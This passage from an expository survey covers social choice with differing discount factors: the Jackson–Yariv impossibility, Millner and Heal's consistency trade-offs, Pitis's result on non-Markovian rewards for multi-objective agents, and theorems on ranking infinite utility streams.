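With equal weights, the first equation gives 0.7. The second equation would then hold only if the average were 0.7² = 0.49, but it is 0.53. Both equations hold only if w is 0 or 1.

A planner could compound a discount factor of 0.7 each year instead of using the weighted sum. She would then overrule unanimous preferences, as the next table shows. Each plan in the table changes the siblings' shared utility in three successive years. Cleo, whose discount factor is also 0.7, ranks the plans as this planner would.

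| | Now | In 1 year | In 2 years | Ana (0.9) | Cleo (0.7) | Ben (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan A | +4.8 | −14 | +10 | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| Plan B | +4.9 | −12 | +7 | −0.23 | −0.07 | +0.65 |

Plan A moves utility from the middle year to the first and last years. Ben likes the early gain and Ana likes the late one, so both prefer the plan to no change, but a planner with a discount factor of 0.7 rejects it. Jackson and Yariv show how to build such a plan whenever society's discount factor lies strictly between its members' factors. The plan must cover at least three dates. With only two dates, averaging the discount factors of people with the same tastes never conflicts with unanimity.

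#### Voting for the median

"Dictator" has a weaker meaning here than in Arrow's theorem. As Pakhnin points out, Jackson and Yariv call someone a dictator if society's preferences match hers in one particular profile. A rule that always adopts the median discount factor is therefore dictatorial in their sense. The person with the median factor changes from profile to profile, though, and such a dictator might be quite acceptable.

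A vote that selects her is harder to find. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo vote on the plans in the table. Ana and Ben prefer plan A to no change, Ben and Cleo prefer plan B to plan A, and Ana and Cleo prefer no change to plan B. The majority preference is circular, even though the siblings differ only in how much they discount the future. Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting over a rich enough set of streams always produces cycles when people have the same tastes and no majority shares a discount factor.

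Pakhnin describes a procedure that avoids the cycle. Each person nominates her favourite plan, and the group then votes only on the nominated plans. The plan of the person with median patience wins, because people less patient than her prefer it to the plans of more patient people, and vice versa. But this works by excluding plans like A, which patient and impatient people would vote together for.

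### Which kind of consistency to give up

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that the impossibility runs together three different properties:

- Stationarity: judged from a single date, the ranking of two options stays the same if we delay both by the same amount.
- Time invariance: the ranking depends on how far away the results are, whatever the calendar date.
- Time consistency: a plan judged best today is still judged best when later dates arrive.

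Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Someone who discounts at a constant rate, but adopts a new rate every birthday, has stationary preferences on any given day without being time-invariant or time-consistent. The siblings' average is time-invariant because it uses equal weights every year. It isn't stationary, since today they would choose 10 units now over 13.5 units in one year, but 13.5 units in two years over 10 units in one year. So it can't be time-consistent either.

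A society that counts both siblings can't be stationary, but it can choose between the other two properties. To be time-consistent, it has to multiply each person's weight by that person's discount factor every year. If Ana and Ben start with equal weights, next summer the ratio is 0.9 to 0.5, or about 64% to 36%. The bigger reunion is then worth (0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5) × 13.5, or about 10.2, which is still more than 10, so the siblings keep to their plan. The jointly owned robot that Critch and Russell described shifts its weights similarly, but it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what happened.

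*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) makes a related criticism, that Jackson and Yariv fix both the weights and the shared stream and so leave out the main tools a group could use to settle such conflicts.

Millner and Heal show that shifting weights give the same result as a constant weight on each sibling's *lifetime* utility, measured from the day they started planning. After ten years, Ana's weight is 357 times Ben's. This may look unfair to Ben, but his utility in year ten counts for little because he himself gave it little weight on the day they started planning.

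#### The twins and the oil field

Millner and Heal illustrate the choice with two cases. In the first, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday, and a planner divides it equally. Ada spends freely for ten years while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner who returns when they are seventy sees that Bertha has more money but treats the sisters' claims as equal, so she gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada. A time-consistent planner lets Bertha keep her savings. Most people would side with the time-consistent planner, because Ada has already enjoyed her share.

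In the second case, a country discovers enough oil to last for generations, and the people alive in each period decide how much to extract. Each generation weighs its own members' opinions afresh. Millner and Heal think time invariance describes this process better because earlier generations have no voice in it. They don't claim it is the right standard for judging the outcome.

Someone with a constant discount rate has all three properties, so we cannot learn from her choices which one society should keep. That requires an ethical judgement. Time consistency makes the weights depend on when planning began, a drawback that is not visible in the twins' case. Two pairs of siblings with identical preferences and options in 2030 may have to choose differently because one pair started planning in 2020 and the other in 2029. An inheritance provides a natural starting date, but a centuries-old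 government has none.

Some evidence suggests that households behave like the time-consistent planner. Millner and Heal cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, which strongly rejected a model with one common discount factor and fixed weights. The study found considerable support for a model in which the weights shift over time as time consistency requires.

### A laboratory test

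Jackson and Yariv also tested how people choose on behalf of others. In a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, 60 participants each made 38 choices that set the payoffs for a group of three. After each round, a computer paired the participants at random, and each received the payoff that their partner's choice gave to one of the three roles. A participant's choices therefore affected only someone else's payoff.

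Nobody had to wait for money. Coloured tokens stood for payments in three successive periods, and a group member with a discount factor of δ received one cent for a blue token, δ cents for a red one and δ² cents for a grey one. This let Jackson and Yariv set the discount factors themselves and rule out inconsistency in the underlying preferences. One pair of choices looked like this:

| | Member with factor 0.2 | Member with factor 0.9 | Third member | Total |
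|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens in period 1 | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 tokens in period 2 | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| | | | | |
| 105 tokens in period 2 | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 tokens in period 3 | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

The second choice is the same as the first, but delayed by one period. Someone who maximises the total takes the early payment in the first choice and the late payment in the second, and so counts as present-biased. Three quarters of the participants were present-biased across such pairs. One person out of sixty (under 2%) was time-consistent. The others were biased towards the future or showed a mixture of inconsistencies. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total, and the rest also gave some weight to equality.

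Random choice would almost never produce so much present bias, but the study does not show that people would abandon their plans. In the main sessions, participants saw only the payoffs, so they could not tell that one choice was a delayed version of another. Participants in extra sessions that displayed the tokens and discount factors chose much the same way, but no time passed between the two choices there either. Millner and Heal object that the experiment therefore tests only stationarity. A test of time consistency would have participants choose a plan, see its first payment go out, and then choose again between what remained of the two plans. Someone who shifted the weights the way time consistency requires would fail Jackson and Yariv's test but pass this one.

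### Separate and shared consumption

Zuber's theorem and Jackson and Yariv's have similar conclusions, but disagreement about how much to discount the future has different effects when people consume separately. If Ana and Ben each have their own money and Ben is less patient, they can trade so that Ben gets more now and Ana gets more later. Both prefer this to an equal split every year.

In the standard models, every efficient plan that gives Ana any weight eventually reduces Ben's consumption to almost nothing, even if he is only slightly less patient than she is. Suppose each sibling's utility is the logarithm of his or her consumption, and a planner maximises the sum of their discounted utilities. Ana's share of consumption starts at 50% and rises to 64% after one year, 85% after three and 99.7% after ten. Pakhnin traces the idea to the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who conjectured in 1928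 that the most patient people would end up owning all the capital.

A planner can avoid this by anticipating her own changes of mind. Pakhnin reports a result by Drugeon and Wigniolle about a planner who gives the siblings equal weight every year and knows she always will. She realises she would later take back whatever Ana had saved at Ben's expense, so she chooses the best plan she will actually follow. If the siblings' tastes differ only in patience, that plan gives them equal consumption every year. It protects Ben from his impatience but also prevents trades that both siblings want.

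Shared consumption avoids this starvation problem because Ana and Ben receive the same stream, but it has no market solution. Villagers who own a meadow can divide it into plots and let each family graze its plot as patiently as it likes. They can't divide a school of fish this way. They can issue tradable quotas to determine who catches the fish, but they first have to agree on the total catch, which depends on how much the future matters. The same is true of a limit on carbon emissions.

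Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) shows that when people have separate streams, society can respect unanimity, be time-consistent and ignore the past only if each person's utility is a sum of separate amounts for each period and society adds these utilities with fixed weights. These conditions are demanding, since they exclude anyone who enjoys a holiday less because she had one last month.

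### Counting future generations

Feng and Ke keep the constant discount rate and weaken the Pareto principle. The usual principle requires a planner to follow the unanimous preferences of people alive now. Feng and Ke require her to follow a preference only if everyone in every present and future generation shares it. In their model, each person lives for one period and cares about the consumption of later generations, but not about the past.

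Suppose Ana's descendants all share her tastes and discount factor, and Ben's all share his. A planner could then use a constant discount factor of 0.95, even though both siblings are less patient than that. The table shows how the generations' preferences add up to the planner's.

| Weight on utility from | Now | In 1 year | In 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's generation | 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
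| Next year's generation | – | 0.25 | 0.135 |
| The generation after that | – | – | 0.2375 |
| Total | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |

The first row is the siblings' ordinary average. Next year's generation cares fully about next year because that is its present, so a weight of 0.25 on that generation raises the total to 0.95. The two-year total is 0.95², as a constant discount rate requires. The planner can continue in this way, giving every person in every generation a positive weight.

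How patient the planner has to be depends on people's tastes. If everyone has the same tastes, Feng and Ke show that any discount factor above the *least* patient person's is enough, so here anything above 0.5 works. If tastes differ enough that nobody's utility function is a weighted sum of other people's, and the horizon is long enough, the planner must be more patient than the *most* patient person. Suppose only Ana's line cares about music. All the weight on future music then comes from people with a factor of 0.9, and adding later generations can only increase that weight, so a constant factor for music can't be lower than 0.9. Since the planner uses the same factor for everything, the highest such limit applies.

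This matters for climate policy, where the economist Nicholas Stern used a near-zero discount rate to argue for strong immediate action, and William Nordhaus replied that the conclusion fails at market rates. Feng and Ke take their result to support a near-zero rate, but the theorem sets only a lower limit on patience. If the most patient person has a discount factor of 0.9, a planner may use 0.91, which is far from a near-zero rate. A near-zero rate follows only if somebody's own rate is close to zero. That may well be true in a large population, but then one unusually patient person sets the minimum patience for society.

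The weaker principle also allows the planner to overrule everyone now alive. Feng and Ke consider this an advantage, because a selfish generation might unanimously choose to ruin the environment. Other economists would go further and ignore people's preferences about later generations' consumption, counting only how each generation's own life goes. In Feng and Ke's sum, future consumption counts both because today's people care about it and because future people will enjoy it. Anyone who thinks this counts the same benefit twice will want a different rule, under which the discount rates of living people may no longer matter.

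### A single reward on an uncertain date

The conflict is milder when each option is a single reward. Jackson and Yariv note that if the dates are known, society can compound the average discount factor, with weights of 0.7, 0.49, 0.343 and so on, and never contradict a unanimous preference.

The problem returns when dates are uncertain. Suppose the siblings can choose between 100 units in one year and 105 units that have a 31% chance of arriving now and a 69% chance of arriving in two years.

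| | Ana (0.9) | Ben (0.5) | Planner using 0.7 | Product of Ana's and Ben's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in one year | 90 | 50 | 70 | 4,500 |
| 105 now or in two years | 91.2 | 50.7 | 68.0 | about 4,620 |

Both siblings prefer the uncertain date, but a planner who uses a discount factor of 0.7 rejects it. A planner who multiplies the siblings' values instead would choose it, because the product is higher whenever both values are higher. This rule therefore respects unanimity. Delaying both options by a year reduces each product to 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of what it was, so their order stays the same. Society's ranking is therefore stationary, and neither sibling is a dictator.

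This method violates the independence axiom. If two lotteries over dates have the same product but Ana prefers one and Ben the other, a coin toss between them has a higher product than either, whereas under independence it must be exactly as good as each. The method also fails for streams with utility at several dates, because adding the same benefit today to two plans can change which one has the higher product.

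### Arrow's last theorem

In the last week of his life, Arrow told the economist Paul Milgrom that his final theorem would be an impossibility result about environmental policy. Milgrom completed the statement and proof in *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem* (2024).

The theorem concerns a group of people or family dynasties who manage something together, such as a fishery. In each period they observe its state and take an action, which affects the chances of each possible next state. A policy specifies what to do in every state, and may include tossing a coin. It is efficient if no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. If everyone has a different discount factor and any state can follow any other, then every efficient policy is one that some member likes best.

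An example shows why compromise fails. Each year Ana and Ben toss a coin to decide who has the house in August, which is worth 1 to the winner. Ana's discount factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5. Each expects 0.5 a year, so the policy is worth 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5 to Ana and 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 1 to Ben. Suppose instead that Ben has the house this August and Ana has it every year afterwards. Ben still gets 1, but Ana gets 9, so the coin toss is inefficient. Among policies that keep the chances the same every year, only those that always give the house to the same sibling are efficient.

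The better plan depends on the date, which Milgrom's definition of a policy does not allow. Because any state can follow any other, the group can't work out the date from the state either. If it could, Milgrom notes, efficient policies might favour impatient people early and patient people later. He adopts the restriction because Arrow held that the date should be irrelevant when we set environmental policy from today onwards.

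The restriction applies only to the policy being judged, which the proof compares with plans that *can* change over time, like the one that gives Ben the first August. The coin toss would be efficient if it were compared only with other date-free policies, since improving one sibling's chance worsens the other's. So someone who accepts that policies shouldn't depend on the date has some reason to reject the comparison that makes compromise look inefficient. As in Jackson and Yariv's theorem, the favoured person may differ from one profile to another.

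### Artificial agents with several aims

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies the problem to artificial agents. In reinforcement learning, designers specify a numerical reward for each step, and the agent learns to maximise the discounted total. The reward is usually Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A household robot might have to combine the aims of a couple, Alice and Bob, who are not equally patient.

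Pitis's example is an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work gives 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

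The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice, so it plays again and ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Suppose the combined preferences must satisfy the vNM axioms, Pareto indifference and time consistency, and must give every objective some weight. Pitis proves that no method of combining Markovian rewards into another Markovian reward can meet these requirements for every possible set of discount factors. The proof uses Harsanyi's theorem to show that the combined value is a weighted sum with fixed weights, and then shows that the combined discount factor would have to equal each objective's own.

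The solution is to let the weights depend on history. After the first day, the agent multiplies the weight on play by 0.5 and the weight on work by 0.9. Playing again before starting work is then worth 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 2.70, so the agent keeps to the plan. It needs to remember only one extra number for each objective, not everything that has happened. Millner and Heal recommend these shifting weights for the twins.

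*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies similar decision problems, in which an agent acts for several people with different discount factors. If people share a factor, we can add their rewards and treat them as one person. The analysis excludes factors that are extremely close together. With factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the more patient person dominates within a few periods, but with 0.9 and 0.899 this takes thousands of periods.

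Pitis doubts that an agent should stay time-consistent forever, because its first set of weights would then determine everything it did later, even if the people it served had changed their minds or died. He proposes "historical discounting", in which the agent gradually replaces its inherited weights with current ones. In one test, the agent's aims changed over ten steps until it valued an occasional day of play. A fully time-consistent agent played once and then worked forever, which was worth 3.20 by its original standards. An agent that kept 90% of its inherited weights at each step played once, worked for 14 steps and then played every tenth step. This was worth 3.105 by the same standards, only about 3% less. The loss is small because impatient people care little about the distant future, but it would be larger if both original objectives had been patient.

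## Ranking streams that never end

We can avoid disputes about discount rates by not discounting at all. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible" and comes only from a weak imagination. With a finite number of generations, we can add up everyone's welfare with equal weights. If the generations never end, this usually fails. For example, one unit of welfare for every generation and two units for every generation both add up to infinity, though everyone prefers the second.

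*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out that the problem can arise even if we are sure the future will end. If the risk of human extinction is 1% a year, we can expect 100 more years. But if the risk is equally likely to be any figure between 0 and 1%, the expected number of years is infinite, because the lowest figures imply such long futures.

Economists usually treat each generation as one person and measure everyone's welfare on a common scale. They look for a social ordering of all possible streams that meets two conditions:

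- Strong Pareto: if one stream is at least as good as another for every generation, and better for at least one, it is better.
- Finite anonymity: if we rearrange the welfare of finitely many generations, the new stream is exactly as good as the old one.

### Why anonymity has to be finite

Full anonymity, on which any rearrangement of a stream is equally good, contradicts strong Pareto. The streams 1,0,1,0,1,0,… and 1,1,1,0,1,0,… each contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so we can rearrange the first into the second by matching ones with ones and zeros with zeros. Full anonymity therefore implies that they are equally good. But the second is better for generation 2 and worse for nobody, so strong Pareto implies that it is better. This can't happen with a finite number of generations, because changing a zero to a one increases the number of ones, and rearranging never does.

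Finite anonymity avoids the contradiction, but it doesn't settle whether 1,0,1,0,… is as good as 0,1,0,1,…, because turning one into the other moves every generation. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, describes an intermediate condition that settles this by dividing the stream into blocks of some fixed length and letting us rearrange the generations within each block. Blocks of two are enough here, and the condition is compatible with strong Pareto.

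### No continuity and no numbers

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, showed that no continuous ordering satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Continuity requires that if every stream in a sequence is at most as good as x, and the sequence converges to y, then y is also at most as good as x. Here, the distance between two streams is the largest difference in any one period.

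To see why, let x be a stream in which every fraction from 0 to 1 is the welfare of exactly one generation. Suppose we take the generations with welfare 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1, raise the lowest to 1 and move each of the others down one step. This only rearranges welfare among finitely many generations, so the new stream and x are equally good. One generation has risen from 0 to 1, and no other has lost more than 1/N. As N grows, the new streams approach one in which that generation still has welfare 1 and every other generation has the same welfare as in x. By continuity, this limit is at most as good as x, but by strong Pareto it is better.

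Continuity of this kind seems easy to give up, because Diamond's measure of distance doesn't depend on how many generations a change affects. If a million generations each lose a millionth of a unit, together they lose a full unit, which is as much as the lowest generation gains.

In 2003 the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that, even without continuity, we cannot give each stream a number, with higher numbers for better streams, and satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. This holds even if every generation's welfare is either 0 or 1.

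The proof starts with a numbered list of all the fractions between 0 and 1. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream that gives generation n a welfare of 1 if the nth fraction is below r, and 0 otherwise. Let y(r) be the same stream with one generation raised from 0 to 1. By strong Pareto, y(r) has a higher number than x(r), which leaves a gap between the two.

Now suppose s is larger than r. Infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, so x(s) has infinitely many ones that x(r) lacks. These outweigh the single extra one in y(r), though we may first have to swap two generations. The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r, so no two real numbers between 0 and 1 have overlapping gaps. This is impossible, because each gap contains a fraction and there are more real numbers than fractions.

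An ordering can exist without such numbers. For example, we can rank all possible pairs of height and weight by height, using weight only to break ties, but we can't represent this ranking by giving each pair a single number.

### Orderings nobody can write down

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that an ordering with both properties exists. He started with the comparisons that the two conditions settle, in which one stream is better than another if some finite rearrangement of it is better for someone and worse for nobody. This leaves most pairs unranked. Edward Szpilrajn had proved that such a ranking can always be extended to a complete one, but his proof relies on the axiom of choice, so it doesn't show how to construct the extension.

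Under this axiom, there is a way to select one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even if no rule specifies which members to select. Bertrand Russell illustrated the idea with shoes and socks. Given infinitely many pairs of shoes, we can select every left shoe. We have no such rule for infinitely many pairs of identical socks, but the axiom implies that a selection still exists. Completing Svensson's ranking takes infinitely many such choices, all consistent with one another.

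Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, showed that we cannot avoid the axiom. Suppose we make two streams, x and y, by tossing a fair coin for each generation to decide whether its welfare is 1 or 0. If the ordering were an ordinary, describable one, there would be some probability that x is better than y. But this assumption leads to a contradiction:

1. Finite rearrangements never affect which stream is better. By a theorem in probability theory, any event that they cannot affect has a probability of 0 or 1.
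2. We made x and y in the same way, so each has the same probability of being better. Both probabilities can't be 1, so both are 0, and the streams are equally good with probability 1.
3. There must then be some fixed stream z that is exactly as good as a random x with probability 1. If we turn over the first coin in x, the result is just as random, so it too is exactly as good as z with probability 1.
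4. The two versions of x are therefore equally good. But they differ only in generation 1's welfare, so by strong Pareto one is better.

So there is no probability that x is better, not even zero. Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that a weaker set of axioms, sufficient for almost all of economics and classical analysis, does not imply that sets without a probability exist, so we cannot use those axioms to prove that the ordering exists. The ordering "cannot be described" in the following sense: even with the full axiom of choice, it is impossible to write down a definition and then prove that the ordering it defines satisfies both conditions.

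In a correction with the same title as Zame's paper, Greinecker and Nielsen prove that some such orderings strictly rank almost every pair of streams. This disproves Zame's further claim that any such ordering must treat almost all pairs as equally good, but it doesn't affect Zame's other results.

Lauwers independently reached a similar conclusion with a weaker Pareto condition, which says society must prefer a change if infinitely many generations gain and nobody loses. He used another result that Ramsey published in 1928. If we colour every pair of whole numbers red or blue, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. The same holds for groups of any fixed finite size. It fails for some colourings of infinite groups, but proving that such a colouring exists requires the axiom of choice.

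Lauwers shows that a social ordering would provide such a colouring. Each infinite set of dates defines two streams. In the first, welfare is 1 from the first date until the second, from the third until the fourth, and so on, and 0 otherwise. The second stream has its ones in the intervals between. Colour the set red if the second stream is better, and blue if it isn't. Deleting the first date from a red set swaps the streams, except that the worse one loses its first run of ones, so the smaller set is blue. Deleting suitable dates from a blue set also gives a red one, so no infinite set of dates has infinite subsets of only one colour.

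The ordering relies more heavily on the axiom of choice than these irregular sets do. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020) proves that neither the existence of a set without a probability nor the existence of a colouring like Lauwers's is enough to guarantee that the ordering exists.

The mathematician Hermann Weyl compared proofs of this kind to announcing that a treasure exists without saying where it is. Lauwers adds that in this case we can be certain nobody will ever reveal the location. A government therefore couldn't use such an ordering to choose between policies.

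### Discounting

Discounting at a constant rate gives a complete, continuous ordering that can be calculated, as long as welfare stays within fixed limits, but it violates finite anonymity. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (Dong-Xuan and Bich, 2024) cites a survey in which economists recommended an average rate of 3.96% a year. At that rate, a unit of welfare 100 years from now counts about 2% as much as a unit today, and a unit 200 years from now counts about 0.04% as much.

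Dong-Xuan and Bich propose a more cautious rule. It values a stream using every discount factor δ, adds a penalty c(δ) that is larger for less plausible factors, and takes the lowest result:

value = lowest over δ of [(1 − δ)(x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ + …) + c(δ)].

They also extend the rule to include "patient" weights, under which removing a stream's first period doesn't change its value. Benefiting a single generation doesn't change the value under these weights either. So when one of them gives the lowest result, helping one generation need not raise the value the rule assigns, and the extended rule violates strong Pareto.

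### Overtaking

An overtaking criterion treats generations equally but leaves some streams unranked. It counts one stream as better than another if, from some date onwards, its running total of welfare stays higher. Suppose the first generation gives up 10 units so that every later generation gains 1. The new stream's total is higher from generation 12 onwards, so the new stream is better by this criterion.

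Other comparisons have no answer:

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Running total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Stream B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

If this pattern continues, the lead keeps changing forever, so overtaking ranks neither stream above the other. We could fill this gap by rearranging blocks of four, which makes the streams equally good, but Lauwers's theorem implies that no rule we can describe fills every gap. If we make two streams by tossing coins, the lead almost certainly keeps changing forever, so overtaking ranks almost no random pairs. Overtaking is more useful for policies that make a lasting difference in one direction.

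The overtaking ranking also cannot be represented by assigning a real number to each stream, as Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007) prove in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*.

*Evaluating the Infinite* uses infinite numbers instead. It gives 1,1,1,… the value ω, 2,2,2,… the value 2ω, and 0,1,1,1,… the value ω − 1. These values satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity. This doesn't contradict Basu and Mitra, because the values are not real numbers. But to value every stream, we have to decide which infinite sets of dates count as "large". For example, A is better than B if the set of dates 1, 5, 9, … is large, and B is better if the set 3, 7, 11, … is. Making all these decisions consistently requires the axiom of choice. If we accept only the comparisons that hold whichever sets we count as large, we get exactly the overtaking criterion.

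The order of births matters under these methods. By overtaking, 1,1,0,1,1,0,… is better than 1,0,1,0,…, although each is a rearrangement of the other. Adding a generation with zero welfare at the start of 1,2,3,… gives 0,1,2,3,…, which is worse. Any Pareto principle requires this second ranking, because taking one unit from everyone would give the same stream. It is still uncomfortable for anyone who thinks that *when* people live makes no difference.

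### Weaker Pareto conditions

We can instead keep anonymity and weaken the Pareto condition, so that society is required to prefer fewer improvements. The table lists progressively weaker Pareto conditions and shows when a numerical index can satisfy each one together with finite anonymity. Each condition requires society to prefer a change that makes the listed generations better off and no generation worse off.

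| Who gains | When an index exists |
|---|---|
| At least one generation | Never |
| A share of generations that doesn't shrink to zero | Never |
| A share that approaches 100% | Only if there are finitely many welfare levels |
| All but finitely many generations | Only if no set of levels forms a ladder without a top or bottom rung |
| Every generation | Same as above |

*On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2020) proves the second result and shows that no explicit ordering exists in that case either. For the third condition, *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) finds that an explicit ordering also requires finitely many levels. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) proves the fourth.

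The sequence of levels …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … has no highest or lowest level. If welfare can be any number between 0 and 1, its possible values include this sequence, so even the weakest condition in the table rules out both an index and an explicit ordering.

If the levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, Dubey and Laguzzi's index exists. It ranks streams by how many generations are at the lowest level, with fewer being better. It breaks ties at the next level, and so on, stopping at the first level that contains infinitely many generations. The index even satisfies full anonymity, since it only counts generations.

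But the index is a poor guide to policy. It favours a plan that gives one generation a welfare of 1 and all the others 2 over a plan that gives two generations 1 and all the others a million. It also treats 1,2,1,2,… and 1,1000,1,1000,… as equally good, although half of all generations are far better off in the second stream.

Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2024), in *Exploring infinite population utilitarianism under strong anonymity*, keep full anonymity but stay closer to utilitarianism. In Ramsey's model of saving, their criterion selects an efficient and sustainable stream. But it violates strong Pareto, as does any criterion with full anonymity.

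### Uncertain streams and infinite populations

Uncertainty about survival can justify something like discounting without treating anyone unequally. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, there is a 37% chance that anyone will be alive in 100 years. Multiplying each generation's welfare by its chance of existing and adding up the results gives a finite total if welfare is bounded. But if the risk could be any figure between 0 and 1%, a constant welfare of 1 again has an infinite expected total.

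Harsanyi's theorem also changes when the population is infinite. With finitely many people, society can give everyone the same positive weight. Suppose it does so for infinitely many generations, so that a unit of welfare for any one of them is worth the same positive amount *a* to society. A unit for each of the first *n* generations is then worth *n* × *a*. By strong Pareto, a unit for every generation is worth more than *n* × *a*, however large *n* is. No real number is that large, so a society that respects strong Pareto and treats generations equally can't satisfy all the vNM axioms.

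McCarthy and colleagues drop continuity, so every generation can have the same infinitely small weight. In one of their examples, society values a stream by the expected welfare of a randomly chosen generation. This ordering satisfies independence and strong Pareto. But because it is also complete and treats generations equally, the results of Zame and Lauwers imply that nobody can describe it explicitly.

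Individual weights may also fail to determine the social ranking. Suppose two societies both weight the welfare of successive generations by ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, but the second society also adds the stream's long-run average welfare. No single generation affects that average, so the two societies agree about the value of any benefit to one generation. They still rank the streams 1,0,0,0,… and 0,0,1,1,1,… differently. The first society values them at ½ and ¼ and prefers the first stream, while the second society values them at ½ and 1¼ and prefers the second stream.

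Infinite values lead to extreme choices under uncertainty. *Evaluating the Infinite* assigns the stream 1,1,1,… the value ω, so a one-in-a-billion chance of it is worth ω divided by a billion. That is still infinite, so the chance beats any guaranteed finite benefit, however large. The paper accepts this consequence and notes that very large finite values cause a similar problem.

If the universe contains infinitely many people spread through space, there is no natural order in which to count them. *Evaluating the Infinite* adds up welfare within an expanding sphere, but the result can depend on where we put the centre. Pivato's *Population ethics in an infinite universe* argues for using average welfare over space and time. If welfare is bounded and spread evenly enough for an average to exist, moving the centre doesn't affect the average, since it changes only a negligible part of a very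 large sphere. But a benefit to any finite number of people doesn't affect the average either, so saving everyone on Earth from a disaster would have no value on this view if humanity would eventually die out anyway.
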